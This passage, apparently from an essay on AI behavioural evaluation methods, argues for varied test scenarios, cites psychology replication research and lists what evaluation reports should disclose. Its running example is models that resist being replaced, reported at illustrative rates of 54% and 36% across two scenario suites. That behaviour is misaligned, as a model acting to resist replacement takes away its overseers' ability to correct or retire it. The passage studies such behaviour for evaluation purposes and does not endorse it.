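A good objection to all this variety is that someone who already knows about a failure may want to measure it precisely. Scenarios that stray from the failure add noise or, as with Bloom's tests of self-preferential bias, elicit it less reliably. Psychologists also limit variety when they remove facial hair from photographs of faces. As Judd and colleagues explain, more uniform stimuli make an effect easier to detect, but the results no longer apply to the faces the researchers excluded.

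Suppose a developer trains a model to stop resisting replacement in situations like the first team's. The most precise way to check whether the training worked on those situations is to run the old and new versions on the same seeded scenarios. If the rate falls from 54% to 30%, it did. But if the rate on the second team's suite moves only from 36% to 35%, the improvement is narrow, which the seeded suite alone could not have shown.

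*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants. It cites research on the "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier choices than individuals. Nearly all of that research relied on one set of stimuli, which later proved highly unrepresentative.

### What to report

Bloom's developers ask users to cite every result together with its seed configuration. This is a good minimum, but the same configuration produces different scenarios on each run, so readers also need the scenarios themselves. A report that offers agreement as evidence should include:

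- the full text of every example, who wrote it, whether its authors tested it on the target models, and how many drafts they dropped
- whether the examples derive from the scenarios used for comparison
- the generator's name, version and training cutoff, and the models used to run and judge the tests
- the number of separate seeds and premises, as well as the number of scenarios and runs
- any changes made during generation, since Meridian Labs documents how users can edit the output of each stage, and any scenarios filtered out
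- results for the model organism and the clean baseline on every suite
- the rate for each scenario, grouped by seed

The last item can change how people interpret an average. Simonsohn reanalyzed a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing when the wrongdoing was intentional. The average over 20 pairs of stories showed a clear effect, but nearly half the pairs showed none.

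Wording also affects whether readers notice that a study used too few examples. Wells and Windschitl asked psychologists to find flaws in a study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. Fewer than 15% of faculty members objected that the study needed more people in those roles when the description called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", compared with 63% when it called them Frank and Judy. Saying that models "resist replacement" can hide a small set of examples in the same way. A clearer statement of the illustrative results above would be that six models resisted in 54% of runs on scenarios generated from one team's 24 examples and in 36% on those generated from another team's, a difference of 18 points with a margin of error of 15.5.
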